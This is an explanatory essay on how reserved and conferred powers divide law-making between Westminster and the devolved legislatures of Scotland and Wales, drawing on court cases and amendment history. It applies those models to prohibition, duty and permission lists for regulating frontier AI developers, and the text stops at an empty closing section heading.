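# Reserved lists and residual powers in rules for frontier AI developers

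## What do reserved and conferred powers mean, and how do they apply to an AI developer?

Reserved powers and conferred powers are two ways of dividing the authority to make laws between a central parliament and a devolved one, which is an elected legislature for part of a country that gets its power from a central statute. Both rely on a list, and no list can name everything. They differ in who controls the matters left off the list. Anyone who drafts a law on what an AI company may do also has to decide who controls the matters it doesn't list.

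The *Scotland Act 1998* set up the Scottish Parliament, and Schedule 5 of the Act lists the matters reserved to the UK Parliament at Westminster. The entries include defence, the currency, outer space, hallmarking and the date of Easter, but none of them, in the version current in August 2026, names AI. The Scottish Parliament therefore controls AI, except where a particular law relates to something on the list. If the Act had instead listed the Scottish Parliament's powers, and the drafters had again not thought of AI, Westminster would control it by default.

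The exception is broad. Schedule 5 lists data protection, consumer protection, product safety and internet services, and much of what a government might want to do about AI involves one of them. In 2023 Scotland's innovation minister, Richard Lochhead, said that the Scottish Parliament has no jurisdiction over AI regulation, according to FutureScot's *Scotland's innovation minister calls for four nation summit on AI*. The WS Society, a body of Scottish solicitors, says more carefully in *Scotland's Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2026-31* that Scotland can regulate AI in devolved areas, but Westminster has reserved significant aspects. The Society's reading fits the text better, because whether the Scottish Parliament can pass a given law depends on what that law is about.

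### The four parts of an allocation

Under the reserved-powers model, the central parliament keeps the listed matters and the devolved body controls everything else, which is called the residue. Scotland has used this model since 1999 and Wales since 2018. Under the conferred-powers model, which Wales used before 2018, the devolved body controls only the listed matters and the central parliament keeps the residue. Northern Ireland has three categories instead of two. A devolved legislature's legal power to pass a given law is called its competence. Either model needs a list, a default for the residue, a test for sorting each case, and a procedure for changing the list.

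Lawyers call one entry in the list a head, although the Scottish Act uses "Head" for a group of entries. Schedule 5 filled about 16 pages as first printed, according to the Wales Governance Centre and the Constitution Unit's *Delivering a Reserved Powers Model of Devolution for Wales* (2015), and its entries vary widely in scope. The entry for "Internet services" is just that phrase, so it can cover services nobody offered in 1998. The entry for data protection covers the "subject-matter" of a 1998 statute and a European directive, and a rule at the end of the Schedule fixes the subject-matter of any such statute as it stood when the Scottish Parliament took up its powers. Many entries also have exceptions, which leave part of the matter to the Scottish Parliament.

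In Scotland, anything that the Act does not expressly reserve counts as devolved, as McKay explains in *How devolution works*, a briefing for the Scottish Parliament. This default affects only subjects the drafters did not anticipate. For a fixed set of subjects, a reserved-powers statute that lists the reserved ones and a conferred-powers statute that lists all the others produce the same division. A new subject that appears on neither list goes to the devolved body under the reserved-powers statute, but to the centre under the conferred-powers statute.

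In practice, nobody can simply invert a list of conferred powers to get a list of reserved powers, or vice versa. The Wales Governance Centre and the Constitution Unit had hoped to draft a list of reserved powers for Wales but gave up. They wrote that inferring such a list from the subjects already devolved "was bound to be unsuccessful" because someone first has to decide what each level of government is for. They also expected the default to affect doubtful cases. If everything unreserved is devolved, a court has reason to read each restriction narrowly, so the devolved body gains a little power even on matters at the edge of a listed entry.

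A Scottish law is outside the Scottish Parliament's competence if it "relates to" a reserved matter. In doubtful cases, a court decides this by looking at the law's purpose, with regard to its effect in all the circumstances. Steel's *Governing AI in the legislative gap* describes NeurEYE, a Scottish project that uses AI to scan retinal images for early signs of dementia. If the Scottish Parliament told hospitals when a doctor must check such a result, the law's purpose would be patient care. Health is devolved, so an indirect effect on the tool's maker would probably not matter. A law setting safety standards for the tool as a product would probably fail, because product safety is a reserved matter. Governments can agree on the wording of a list and still disagree about whether it covers a particular law. *What powers does the Senedd have?* (Senedd Research, 2026) notes that such disagreements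 are not uncommon in Wales. The UK Supreme Court has the final say.

How long a bad allocation lasts depends on the procedure for changing the list. In Scotland, either government can propose a change under section 30 of the Scotland Act 1998, but the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the Scottish Parliament must all approve it. In 2013 they approved an order that temporarily gave the Scottish Parliament power to legislate for an independence referendum. Westminster remains sovereign, so it can also amend the Act by passing another one. It can even legislate on devolved matters, though by convention it does not normally do so without the Scottish Parliament's consent. Because the list can be changed, the default decides only who can act on a new matter at once and who must change the law first.

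### From parliaments to developers

All four parts apply to an AI developer, with the developer in the place of the devolved body and the regulator in the place of Westminster. The list names what the developer may not do, and the default leaves it everything else. Definitions settle whether a given model or act falls under an entry. The legislature can amend the list, and sometimes it lets a minister or regulator do so. The developer has less say over amendments than the Scottish Parliament, which votes on section 30 orders, because a company can lobby against an amendment but has no vote on it.

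A rule that lists what a developer may not do leaves everything else to the developer, just as Scotland's reserved list leaves all other matters devolved. This is a prohibition list. The alternative is a permission list, which applies the conferred-powers model to a company by allowing a developer to do only what the law names or an authority approves.

Most AI law so far fits neither description neatly, because it imposes duties and bans little. A duty list names the activities or risks that require a developer to act, for example by running tests, keeping records or reporting incidents. The largest example is the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits a few practices but works mainly through duties. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Government Explanatory Memorandum* (2024) describes the Act as a uniform legal framework for developing, marketing and using AI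 systems.

| Kind of list | Effect on a listed act | Position of an unlisted act |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition list | The developer may not do it | The developer decides |
| Duty list | The developer may do it, and must meet the duties | The developer decides, free of those duties |
| Permission list | The developer may do it | The developer must first get approval |

A duty list works like a prohibition list for anything it leaves out. If no entry applies to a developer, the developer has no obligations under either list.

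The analogy with devolution is weak in one respect. Westminster reserves the currency so that it can run it, but a regulator that forbids a company to build something does not then build it itself. When the rules apply to a developer, "control" of a matter means only the power to decide whether it happens and on what terms.

### Who holds the residue in English law

Even before Parliament writes any list, English law has a default rule for who holds the residual powers. Judges stated it in a case about stag hunting. Somerset County Council had banned the hunt from land it owned in the Quantock Hills because it accepted the argument that the hunt was cruel. A private landowner could have done the same for any reason or none, but Mr Justice Laws ruled against the council in 1994. He held that individuals "may do anything … which the law does not prohibit", whereas whatever a public body does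 "must be justified by positive law" (both quoted in *Muddled thinking in the Supreme Court on the "third source"*, on the blog Public Law for Everyone, 2013). The council lost again on appeal the following year. The senior judge, Sir Thomas Bingham, said a council may not do "anything save what the law expressly or impliedly authorises", as quoted in the case note *Regina v Somerset County Council Ex Parte Fewings and Others*.

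The appeal judges had trouble finding the statute that applied. They settled on a 1972 provision about acquiring land, although the council had owned the land for more than seventy years, and one judge thought the provision "singularly inapt" to decisions about managing it. When someone challenges a public body's action, the body has to find a statute that allows it, which a private landowner never has to do.

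An earlier case concerned telephone tapping. James Malone, an antique dealer on trial in 1978 for handling stolen goods, learned that the police held details of one of his telephone conversations. The Post Office, which ran the telephones, had intercepted it under a warrant from the Home Secretary. The government had introduced such warrants in 1937 by administrative decision. Malone sued, and the judge, Sir Robert Megarry, found that tapping infringed none of his rights. It involved no trespass, nobody owned the words on the line, and English law contained no general right of privacy and no duty of confidence that covered the case. Megarry concluded that tapping was lawful "simply because there is nothing to make it unlawful", in a passage that the European Court of Human Rights reproduced in *Malone v. the United Kingdom* (1984).

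Megarry did not like where this left telephone users. According to the summary in *Malone v Commissioner of the Police for the Metropolis (No 2)*, he said that the subject "cries out for legislation", but that it was "no function of the courts to legislate in a new field". The government announced in 1980 that it would not legislate, and the residual power to tap telephones stayed with whoever had the equipment. The Strasbourg court did not rule until 1984, when it held in *Malone v The United Kingdom* that English law on tapping lacked the minimum legal protection owed to citizens of a democracy.

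Malone's case also weakens the rule about public bodies, since the tapping was for the police. Legal scholars disagree about how much. Bruce Harris holds that government has a "third source" of authority besides statute and the royal prerogative, which is the ordinary person's freedom to do harmless things such as sign contracts and hand out information. The House of Lords Constitution Committee, in *The pre-emption of Parliament*, rejected the broader idea that ministers can do anything a private person can, but accepted that the Crown's position differs from that of bodies created by statute, such as councils. The courts have yet to settle the exact extent of the Crown's powers. The limit on coercion is firmer. In a 2013 immigration case that Public Law for Everyone discusses, Lord Sumption said that a minister cannot adopt coercive measures without specific statutory authority. On that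 view, a minister without such authority could publish a warning about an AI model or sign a voluntary agreement with its developer, but could not order the developer to withdraw the model.

Writers often trace the rule back to *Entick v Carrington*, a 1765 case in which an author successfully sued the royal agents who had entered his house and seized his papers. The chief justice, Lord Camden, may never have said the line they often quote from him, "If it is law, it will be found in our books." In *A New Report of Entick v. Carrington (1765)*, Arvind and Burset (2022) published a manuscript report of the judgment that they consider more reliable than the printed ones. It does not contain the line, so the stag-hunting case is the safer authority for the rule.

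A company counts as a private person, so it holds the residual powers unless a statute takes them away. A regulator set up by statute, like the council, has only the powers its statute gives it. If the statute lets it act on five named risks, it has no power over a sixth. An unlisted matter is therefore left to the developer, both because the developer needs no permission and because the regulator has no power to intervene. A permission list removes both reasons. It makes the activity unlawful without approval and gives the regulator a general power to refuse, which it can use on things that nobody named.

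An unlisted act can still be unlawful, because the residue covers only what other laws leave open. Megarry held phone tapping lawful only after rejecting arguments based on trespass, property, privacy and confidence. An AI developer is likewise subject to the law of contract, negligence, copyright and data protection. The WS Society points out that Scotland has no comprehensive AI statute and relies on such existing laws and on sector-specific rules.

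### Why the residue is large for general-purpose models

NeurEYE has one use, and a regulator could write it on a licence. A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks, chosen by the user, and other companies can build it into many products. The same model may draft a lease, find a fault in a program and explain a blood test, and its developer did not have to plan for any of these in particular. A list of its uses would have to cover almost everything people ask for in writing. It would also go out of date, because customers keep finding new uses and a developer cannot fully predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do.

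A prohibition list will miss some harmful uses, and a duty list will miss some risks, because nobody foresaw them. A permission list drawn up use by use would exclude many harmless uses for the same reason. A workable permission list for a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) would probably have to cover approved models, or approved steps such as training or release, instead of individual uses.

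## Why did Wales give up a list of conferred powers?

In 2014 the UK Supreme Court let the Welsh legislature set wages for farm workers, although no statute gave it power over employment. Seven months later, although health was on the legislature's list of powers, the court stopped it from charging employers for the treatment of asbestos victims. By then an official commission had recommended replacing the list of conferred powers, mainly because nobody could say with confidence where the legislature's powers ended.

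### How the 2006 Act worked

The Government of Wales Act 2006 gave the National Assembly for Wales, now called the Senedd, its law-making powers in stages. From 2007 the Assembly could legislate only on narrow "matters" that Westminster added one at a time. The only matter in agriculture was the red meat industry. After a referendum in 2011, Schedule 7 came into force, with a much broader list of subjects under 20 headings. The first entry under the farming heading was "Agriculture".

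Under the main test, in section 108, a provision of a Welsh bill was within the Assembly's competence if it related to at least one listed subject and did not fall within any exception. Judges decided what a provision related to by its purpose and effect, as in Scotland. Further limits concerned matters such as human rights and the powers of UK ministers. Elisabeth Jones (2014), then the Assembly's chief lawyer, counted ten tests in all in her lecture *Who Cares About Clarity*.

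An exception listed under one heading of the Schedule applied to all the others. The Commission on Devolution in Wales' *Legislative Powers to Strengthen Wales* gives the example of broadcasting, an exception under the heading for culture. The heading for the Welsh language did not mention broadcasting, but the Assembly still could not legislate for the use of Welsh on television. Anyone drafting a clause on one subject had to check the exceptions under every heading.

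Many subjects, including employment, the criminal law and the armed forces, were listed neither as powers nor as exceptions. Under a conferred-powers model, these silent subjects should have belonged to Westminster as part of the residue, but a single bill could concern both a listed subject and a silent one. According to Jones, lawyers in Cardiff called the silent subjects "phantom exceptions" because they deterred people even though the Act did not contain them. Sherlock, in *Supreme Court ruling on Welsh legislation*, describes a proposal to ban the smacking of children. Protecting children was on the list but the criminal law was not, and in 2013 a Welsh minister worried that a ban would bring a challenge from London.

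### Farm wages

In 2013 the UK Parliament abolished the Agricultural Wages Board, which set minimum pay for farm workers in England and Wales. The Welsh Government wanted to keep something like it for the 13,300 farm workers in Wales. The Assembly passed a bill that let Welsh ministers set minimum pay rates, holidays and other terms of employment, with a new panel to draft the orders. The bill left out pensions, which were an exception under Schedule 7. The Attorney General, the UK government's chief legal adviser, referred the bill to the Supreme Court before it could become law.

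He argued that the bill was really about employment and industrial relations, and that agriculture was just the industry it applied to. Employment law normally sets the same minimum standards across the UK, so that no employer gains an advantage by moving from one nation to another. A separate Welsh scheme would disturb that uniformity. The UK farming ministry had presented the Board's abolition as part of a review of employment law. He said the court should identify the bill's real purpose and classify the bill accordingly.

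In *Agricultural Sector (Wales) Bill* (2014), the UK Supreme Court accepted that he was broadly right about the bill's effects and that one could reasonably classify it as relating to employment, but unanimously upheld it. The court held that "agriculture" in Schedule 7 meant the industry "in all its aspects", so a law to support the farm workforce related to it, and that no exception applied. If a bill "fairly and realistically" met the test in section 108, it did not matter that it might also relate to an unlisted subject. Ruling otherwise would have meant adding an exception for employment to the Act, when Parliament had written a much narrower one for pensions.

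The judges also refused to consider letters from 2005 in which the two governments had discussed whether the agriculture entry should mention the Wages Board, since Parliament had never seen them. This helped the Assembly, because its power then depended on the wording of the entry and not on what ministers had privately understood by it.

This gave the Assembly some of the residual power that the conferred-powers model was supposed to keep from it. Westminster still had sole control over a subject the statute didn't mention, unless a bill was fairly connected with something on the list. Jones pointed out that the Assembly could not write a general employment code but could now regulate employment in farming. She thought it could also change the law of tort, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, as part of a bill on housing or the environment.

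The Assembly could now do more than the Scottish Parliament on some subjects. The armed forces and firearms are reserved in Scotland, and a Scottish provision that relates to a reserved matter is invalid even if it also relates to a devolved one. In Wales the armed forces and firearms were silent subjects, so a health or education bill might have been able to include provisions on them.

A conferred list could have produced different results. Jones notes that the judges could have looked for a bill's "centre of gravity", or separated its dominant purpose from its secondary ones. Either approach would have kept more of the residue at Westminster, but would have caused an argument over every mixed bill.

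### Asbestos costs

Mick Antoniw, a Labour member of the Assembly, proposed the other bill. It would have required anyone who paid compensation to a victim of an asbestos-related disease, usually a former employer, to also repay the Welsh NHS for the victim's treatment. The employer's insurer would have had to cover this new cost, even under a policy issued decades earlier. The bill relied on the listed subject "Organisation and funding of national health service". Insurers disputed the bill throughout its passage. In *Referral of the Recovery of Medical Costs for Asbestos Diseases (Wales) Bill*, the Welsh Government's law officer, Theodore Huckle (2015), explained that he considered the bill valid but had referred it to the court himself to settle the point before it took effect.

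In *Recovery of Medical Costs for Asbestos Diseases (Wales) Bill* (2015), all five UK Supreme Court judges found the bill outside the Assembly's competence as it stood, but they split three to two on the reasons. Lord Mance, for the majority, was willing to assume that "funding" could include raising money. But he held that "relates to" required "more than a loose or consequential connection", a phrase he took from a Scottish case, and he found no closer connection between the health service and these employers. Patients who pay prescription charges, by contrast, get something from the NHS in return. He reasoned that if earmarking the money for the NHS were enough, there would be no real limit on whom the Assembly could charge.

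Lord Thomas, joined by Lady Hale, read the same entry more widely. He thought "funding" had to mean raising money, because other parts of the Act already dealt with allocating it. On his reading, the Assembly could charge patients for treatment, and patients could recover the charge from the employers who had made them ill. Billing the employers directly was a simpler way to collect it. He rejected only the clause on insurers. The majority also objected that the whole bill breached the property rights of employers and insurers by rewriting old obligations, so it would have failed even with a generous reading of the list.

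The two rulings are formally compatible. The farm bill related to a listed subject and the asbestos bill did not, so the court never had to decide what to do about a silent subject. But part of Lord Mance's objection was that the asbestos bill amounted to "rewriting the law of tort", and tort was a silent subject. After the farm wages ruling, an overlap with a silent subject was not supposed to count against a bill. In his defence, the effect on tort could be treated as evidence of how far the bill had strayed from health. That is a fair defence, but it means that a silent subject can still defeat a bill by making the bill's link to a listed subject look weak.

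The Assembly's Presiding Officer, Rosemary Butler, had to give members her view on whether each bill was within competence, and she predicted these outcomes badly. The IWA, a Welsh think tank, reported that she raised concerns about the legality of the farm bill, but the court unanimously upheld the bill. She considered the insurance clause in the asbestos bill valid, but all five judges rejected it. The choice of judges may also have mattered. In *Confusion and Retreat*, Tomkins (2015) asked how Lords Kerr and Reed, who had sat on the farm case, would have voted on the asbestos bill if the court had added them to the panel.

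Tomkins, a law professor at Glasgow, also objected to borrowing the Scottish phrase. If a law must have more than a loose connection with a head to "relate to" it, fewer laws will relate to any head. This strict reading leaves the Scottish Parliament with more power, because the heads in Scotland list what belongs to Westminster, but it left the Welsh Assembly with less, because the heads in Wales listed what belonged to the Assembly. Lord Mance had considered the difference between the two Acts and saw no reason to give the words a different meaning. He may be right about the words, but Tomkins is right that a strict reading favours whoever holds the powers that are not listed.

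### How tightly a permission list binds

Under Schedule 7 the Assembly was in much the same position as an AI developer under a permission list. Suppose a regulator licenses a company to do "safety research", and the company trains a more capable model to study its dangers. By the reasoning in the farm wages case, the training fairly relates to safety research and no exception mentions it, so the licence covers it, even though the same run is also an ordinary step in developing a better product. But by Lord Mance's reasoning, the regulator could object that the connection is too loose.

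The same licence wording can restrict a developer more or less, depending on how broadly a court or regulator reads the list's categories of permitted activity. A list for general-purpose models is likely to need broad categories. The regulator could add an exception for training above a certain scale, but someone has to think of each exception in advance, which is also the difficulty with a prohibition list.

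### The case for changing the model

The Commission on Devolution in Wales, usually called the Silk Commission after its chair, Paul Silk, recommended a reserved-powers model in March 2014. The farm wages ruling came four months later, so the contradictory judgments can't have been the commission's reason, although both bills were already before the court.

The Commission put certainty first. Readers of Schedule 7 had to compare a list of subjects with a list of exceptions, and still had no clear answer for a subject on neither list. A reserved-powers statute would need only one list. Alan Trench, a devolution scholar, told the Commission that opponents of a Welsh law would also have to identify the reservation it infringed, whereas under Schedule 7 its supporters had to identify a power that allowed it.

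The Commission also wanted to start again. Officials had drafted Schedule 7 quickly, apparently thinking they could amend it before it came into force, but the referendum came sooner than they expected. The Commission tried to find out why there was an exception for local councils that give advice and assistance overseas, and never fully succeeded. With a new list, the UK government would have to defend each reservation in public.

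The figures on litigation were less persuasive than they looked. Since 2011 law officers had referred three Welsh bills to the Supreme Court, but had brought no such case to a hearing against Scotland or Northern Ireland, whose legislatures had passed more than 200 Acts between them. However, Jones counted about 20 challenges to Scottish Acts since 1999, all from private parties. Most concerned human rights, which would be an issue under any model. She counted three disputes peculiar to devolution in three years for Wales, and two in fifteen years for Scotland. That difference supported the Commission's argument, but it rested on very few cases.

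Hardly anyone who gave evidence wanted to keep conferred powers. The UK government's Welsh Secretary did, and Senedd Research's *Reserved vs. Conferred powers* (2013) opens with his remark from the same year that nobody had ever told him, hand on heart, that Wales needed a Scottish-style settlement. The Commission set out the case for conferred powers fairly fully. Wales had received its powers gradually, and while they were few, a list of them would be shorter than a list of everything else. Ministers had also warned in 2005 that a reserved-powers model could split the legal system Wales shares with England unless Westminster reserved the basic rules of civil and criminal law, which they doubted anyone could define. The Commission replied that the Scotland Act 1978, which Parliament repealed after a failed referendum, had defined them in two lists.

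The argument for leaving new matters with Westminster was harder to answer, because it depends on whom one trusts to handle them. The Commission called reversing the default "a significant transfer of risk" to the Assembly but still recommended it. It also warned that the new model would not solve every problem. Its evidence included the point that judges might interpret a conferred subject more generously than the areas left between reservations. That point looks stronger in hindsight than it probably did at the time, because judges interpreted agriculture generously that July.

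### The change in 2018

The farm wages ruling gave the UK government its own reason to want a reserved list, which would let it keep the subjects on which the Act was silent by naming them. The Assembly passed an all-party motion for the new model in October 2014, but it had more to lose from a badly drawn list than it had a year earlier. When the UK government published a draft bill, Butler complained of "significant roll-back", because many matters that had not been exceptions had become reservations. In the debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Draft Wales Bill Debate* (2016), Stephen Crabb, by then Welsh Secretary, responded by asking whether Parliament had ever intended to devolve all the subjects the Act didn't mention. Given the model it chose, Parliament probably hadn't, but the Act it passed let the Assembly make laws that affected them.

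The *Wales Act 2017* replaced section 108 with a new section 108A, which took effect on 1 April 2018. A provision is now outside the Senedd's competence so far as it relates to a matter reserved in a long new list, Schedule 7A. The test of purpose and effect remains. According to the Senedd, many subjects that the old list did not mention are now expressly reserved, including employment, immigration and defence. Law Wales, an official guide to Welsh law, says that the presumption now favours devolution but that the change was not significant in practice because of what the new list reserves. If Wales follows the Scottish rule on overlaps, a bill that relates to employment will now fail even if it also relates to agriculture, unless the list makes an exception, as Scotland's does for farm wages.

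## What happens under a reserved list when something new appears?

Whether a new matter goes to the devolved body under a reserved list depends largely on how drafters worded the existing heads years earlier. Since 1999, gaps have emerged in the Scottish list on newly regulated health workers and on Antarctica. An assisted dying bill and AI raised the opposite problem, because no head names either but several cover parts of both.

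### Subjects and named Acts

Some heads in Schedule 5 of the *Scotland Act 1998* reserve a named subject to Westminster, such as the regulation of activities in outer space or "financial services", with banking and insurance given as examples. A head like this also covers new developments in its subject. Nobody sold cryptocurrency in 1998, but a Scottish law on cryptocurrency accounts would very likely relate to financial services. The drafters also named a few technologies that presumably worried officials at the time, including electronic encryption, human genetics and xenotransplantation (transplanting animal organs or tissue into people).

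Other heads refer to a statute. Westminster keeps "the subject-matter of" the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, the Firearms Acts 1968 to 1997 and, for most purposes, the Medicines Act 1968. This saves the drafter from defining drugs or firearms again. But if the reference included later amendments, Westminster could enlarge its reserved powers just by adding a new topic to the Medicines Act. Paragraph 5(1) of Part III of the Schedule prevents this by fixing each named Act as it stood on "the principal appointed day", 1 July 1999.

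The rule fixes the subject, but probably not every detail. A drug first made in 2010 can still belong to the subject of the 1971 Act, if that subject is the control of dangerous drugs. A topic that Parliament added to a named Act after 1999 is outside the head until somebody rewrites that head. When Parliament passed a new postal Act in 2000, for example, ministers had to replace the head on posts that December. Several heads now have their own dates. One exception for food safety refers to the law as it stood on 7 December 2004, and part of the head on elections to the law as it stood when the Scotland Act 2016 received Royal Assent. The data protection head still refers to the Data Protection Act 1998, which Parliament replaced in 2018.

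Anyone drafting rules for AI developers has the same choice. An entry on "models that could help someone make a biological weapon" can apply to models that don't exist yet, but developers and regulators will argue about which models it covers. An entry tied to a particular dated version of a technical standard is easier to apply, but somebody has to keep updating it.

### Health professions

Westminster also keeps "Regulation of the health professions", but a definition limits this to the professions regulated by nine named Acts, from the Pharmacy Act 1954 to the Nurses, Midwives and Health Visitors Act 1997. When governments later began to regulate other groups of health workers, control over those groups went to Scotland because the reservation did not cover them.

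According to the Scottish Government, the devolved groups include practitioner psychologists, operating department practitioners, dental nurses and pharmacy technicians. The General Dental Council regulates both the dentist and the dental nurse in a surgery, but only Westminster can legislate for the dentist, while legislation for the nurse needs the Scottish Parliament's approval. The governments have managed this by co-operating, with the UK health department leading the work and all four countries of the UK committed to common standards.

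The royal colleges, which are professional bodies for doctors and other clinicians, still thought the arrangement unsatisfactory. They told the Calman commission, a review of Scottish devolution, that standards might fragment. The UK Department of Health was less concerned and sought no change to the reservation, because in practice both governments had always tried to apply a UK-wide framework. An MP quoted the department's evidence in the debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Scotland Bill* (2011).

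The UK government nevertheless put a clause in its Scotland Bill to take back all the health professions. In the Lords debate in Parallel Parliament's *Scotland Bill Debate* (2012), the minister, Lord Wallace of Tankerness, explained that the 1998 Act could not cover professions regulated under later statutes. He also had to correct the new clause, because Scottish officials had noticed that its wording might include social care workers, whom Scotland regulated under its own law and whom the UK government did not want to take over. The government had not considered this group when it widened the definition, and it needed an amendment to exclude them.

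The final Act did not include the clause. The Scottish Government opposed the clause in principle, and the convention on consent also covers changes to the Scottish Parliament's powers. In March 2012 the two governments announced terms on which the Scottish Government would support the bill, as a speaker recalled in the Commons debate (Parallel Parliament, 2012). Anne McGuire, a Labour MP, accepted the clause's removal because the Scottish Government had given assurances that strategic regulation of health professionals would continue, according to the same day's record (Parallel Parliament, *Scotland Bill Debate*, 2012). In May 2026 the definition in the *Scotland Act 1998* still listed the same nine Acts.

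UK ministers presumably judged that a few professions weren't worth risking the whole bill for. But the default meant they had to ask. A regulator would face a similar problem if it tried to restrict an activity that AI companies had already built products on. Although the companies would have no vote, they would have customers, revenue and a reason to resist.

### Antarctica

The same bill filled another gap without any trouble. In 1998 the drafters had reserved outer space but forgotten Antarctica, so on paper Scotland had the power to regulate activities there. Lord Wallace told the Lords that this came to light only when officials were preparing a separate bill on Antarctica.

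Lord Boyd of Duncansby, a former Scottish minister, said he had never known of the responsibility for regulating activities in Antarctica. Lord McConnell, who had been First Minister for five and a half years, said he had known, but that nobody had ever asked him a parliamentary question or written to him about it. Lord Wallace, who had been his deputy, said McConnell had not told him. A new head on the reserved list, "Regulation of activities in Antarctica", took effect on 1 July 2012.

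The omission did no harm for 13 years because nobody in Edinburgh wanted to use the power. It was also easy to correct, since nobody in the debate wanted Scotland to keep it. Dental nurses and psychologists were different because the Scottish Government cared who regulated them. An AI developer that finds a profitable activity outside the rules is unlikely to wait that long to pursue it.

### Assisted dying

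In March 2024 Liam McArthur, a Liberal Democrat member of the Scottish Parliament, introduced a bill to let terminally ill adults get help from health professionals to end their lives. No head of the reserved list mentions assisted dying, and health is devolved. McArthur and the Presiding Officer both stated that the bill was within the Parliament's powers.

The Scottish Government disagreed, because parts of the bill touched on listed subjects. The Scottish Affairs Committee's *Draft Scotland Act 1998 (Modification of Schedule 5) Order 2026* (2026), a House of Commons report, describes three overlaps. The bill let Scottish ministers specify the drugs and devices, which came under the head on medicines, medical supplies and poisons. Some provisions on the professionals involved might relate to the regulation of the health professions, since the nine Acts cover doctors and nurses. The protection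 for staff who refused to take part might also relate to employment.

For the drugs and devices, the two governments agreed to change the list with an order under section 30. The governments agree the text, and the Commons, the Lords and the Scottish Parliament must then approve it without amendment. The King makes the order at a meeting of the Privy Council. Governments used this procedure 16 times between 1999 and 2015, mostly for minor adjustments, and then did not use it for a decade. Earlier orders let the Scottish Parliament legislate on fire safety on construction sites, for instance, according to SPICe Spotlight's *Orders made under section 30 and section 104 of the Scotland Act* (2026).

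The 2026 order gave the Scottish Parliament very little freedom. MSPs could empower Scottish ministers to identify the substances and devices, but only with the agreement of a UK Secretary of State. They could also empower the Secretary of State to regulate those substances and devices without Scottish agreement. They could not require or rule out any particular substance, set a deadline for the regulations or impose a duty on the Secretary of State. The exception covered only a bill passed on or before 7 May 2026, the day of the next Scottish election.

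The Scottish Affairs Committee called this transfer of power "in effect, circular", because the UK government kept the final say over what it was transferring. No earlier section 30 order had given UK ministers such a role. UK ministers replied that medicines regulation had to stay consistent across the country, and that a single regulator would otherwise have to enforce two systems. The Committee also asked for the full House of Commons to debate the order because of its constitutional importance, but MPs considered it in a smaller committee (Hansard, 2026).

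The main dispute was about what the order left out. In September 2025 the Scottish Government had asked for an order covering only drugs and devices, but in November it proposed adding the health professions and employment. The UK government refused because it wanted to change the devolution settlement as little as necessary. It planned for MSPs to remove the doubtful provisions before their final vote. If the bill passed, the UK government could fill the gaps with an order under section 104 of the Act, which makes consequential changes to other laws after a Scottish Act has passed. Only the UK Parliament considers a section 104 order, and such an order cannot widen the Scottish Parliament's competence.

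In the debate in Westminster Brief's *Scotland Act 1998 (Modification of Schedule 5) Order 2026* (2026), Lord Keen of Elie asked the House of Lords to express regret that the order was so narrow. He said a section 104 order could fix a flawed Act but not an invalid one. If the bill as a whole regulated the medical profession, he argued, it would be outside the Scottish Parliament's competence, and nothing London did later could save it. The minister answered that drugs were fundamental to the scheme, while professional training and employment protection were consequences of it.

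Lord Keen was right about the limits of section 104. But the bill might have been valid without the doubtful provisions, so his conclusion depends on how much of the regulation of doctors would have remained in it. Another peer objected, more practically, that MSPs would have to vote without knowing what the later orders would contain, while the UK government would not settle the orders until it knew what MSPs had passed. The Committee had suggested publishing drafts before the vote. The minister said it was for the Scottish Government to request such orders, and that the bill could still change.

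On 17 March 2026 MSPs rejected the bill by 69 votes to 57, with one abstention, according to The Irish Times' *Scottish parliament votes against legalising assisted dying after emotional debate* (2026). The exception was still printed in Schedule 5 that August, although its deadline had passed and no Act could use it. A similar bill in the new Parliament would raise the same problem.

The Scottish Government had identified the problem with drugs by September 2024, and the order went before the three chambers in February 2026. Changing one entry for one bill took about 17 months, even though both governments were officially neutral on assisted dying and wanted MSPs to be able to vote. An AI regulator that has to amend its list through a legislature could easily wait as long, and a developer that opposed the change would have an incentive to prolong the process.

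### Who controls AI regulation in the UK

Like Schedule 5, the list that Parliament enacted for Wales in 2017 does not name AI, but ministers in Scotland and Wales have described AI regulation as largely or wholly reserved. The Welsh economy minister wrote that "AI Regulation is a reserved matter" in Miles (2024), a written answer to a member of the Senedd. In remarks quoted by FutureScot, the Scottish minister Richard Lochhead based his view on the "levers" that the UK government controlled, including data protection, consumer protection, employment, medical devices, telecommunications, financial services and self-driving cars.

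They are mostly right, because several broad heads can apply to a single product. If a company offers a chatbot to the public, Westminster controls the "safety of, and liability for, services supplied to consumers", as well as internet services. If the company trained the chatbot on personal information or copyrighted books, the heads on data protection and intellectual property apply. The WS Society concludes that Scotland cannot settle the dispute over AI and copyright alone. If a manufacturer builds the model into a device, the head on product safety applies too. Even a duty to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon would probably relate to a reserved matter, since one head covers the control of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. A general Scottish law on AI safety would relate to several of these heads.

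Both ministers still overstated how much is reserved. Miles was answering a question about AI in the workplace. Employment is reserved in Wales, so his answer was right for the workplace but too sweeping about AI in general. Lochhead included human rights in his list, although Schedule 5 expressly leaves Scotland free to observe and implement obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights.

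The devolved legislatures keep control over how the services they run, such as hospitals and schools, use AI, and over some other devolved subjects. Senedd Research's *To boldly go* (2024) describes amendments to a Welsh elections bill that were meant to make the use of AI in Senedd election material more transparent. The amendments failed, but Mick Antoniw, who had sponsored the asbestos bill and was by then a minister, said they raised "significant issues".

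The Scottish Government has mostly accepted this division. In *Scotland's Artificial Intelligence strategy 2026-2031*, ministers promise to review by 2027 whether devolved sectors need extra safeguards. For everything else, they plan to lobby the UK government for UK-wide rules that are based on the principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and compatible with access to European markets.

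Internal use, meaning a developer's use of a model it has not released to the public, is the hardest case to place. Suppose a company trained a powerful model in Edinburgh and used it only for its own research. It would not be supplying a service to consumers, and it might have no product to sell. The UK government could rely on the reservation for national security, or on the reservation for health and safety, which covers the subject of a 1974 Act that protects the public as well as workers from risks created by people at work. Either argument might well succeed against a Scottish law on catastrophic risks, but the UK government would have to make it, which it would hardly need to do for a public chatbot.

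Westminster does not have to regulate a subject that is reserved to it. In 2023 Lochhead worried that the UK government's "hands-off, non statutory regulation" would not meet Scotland's needs. The following year the UK government confirmed that its framework would rest on five principles without legal force. Broad reservations can therefore stop the Scottish Parliament from acting where Westminster has not legislated, leaving developers free to do anything the general law allows.

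### Reserving too much

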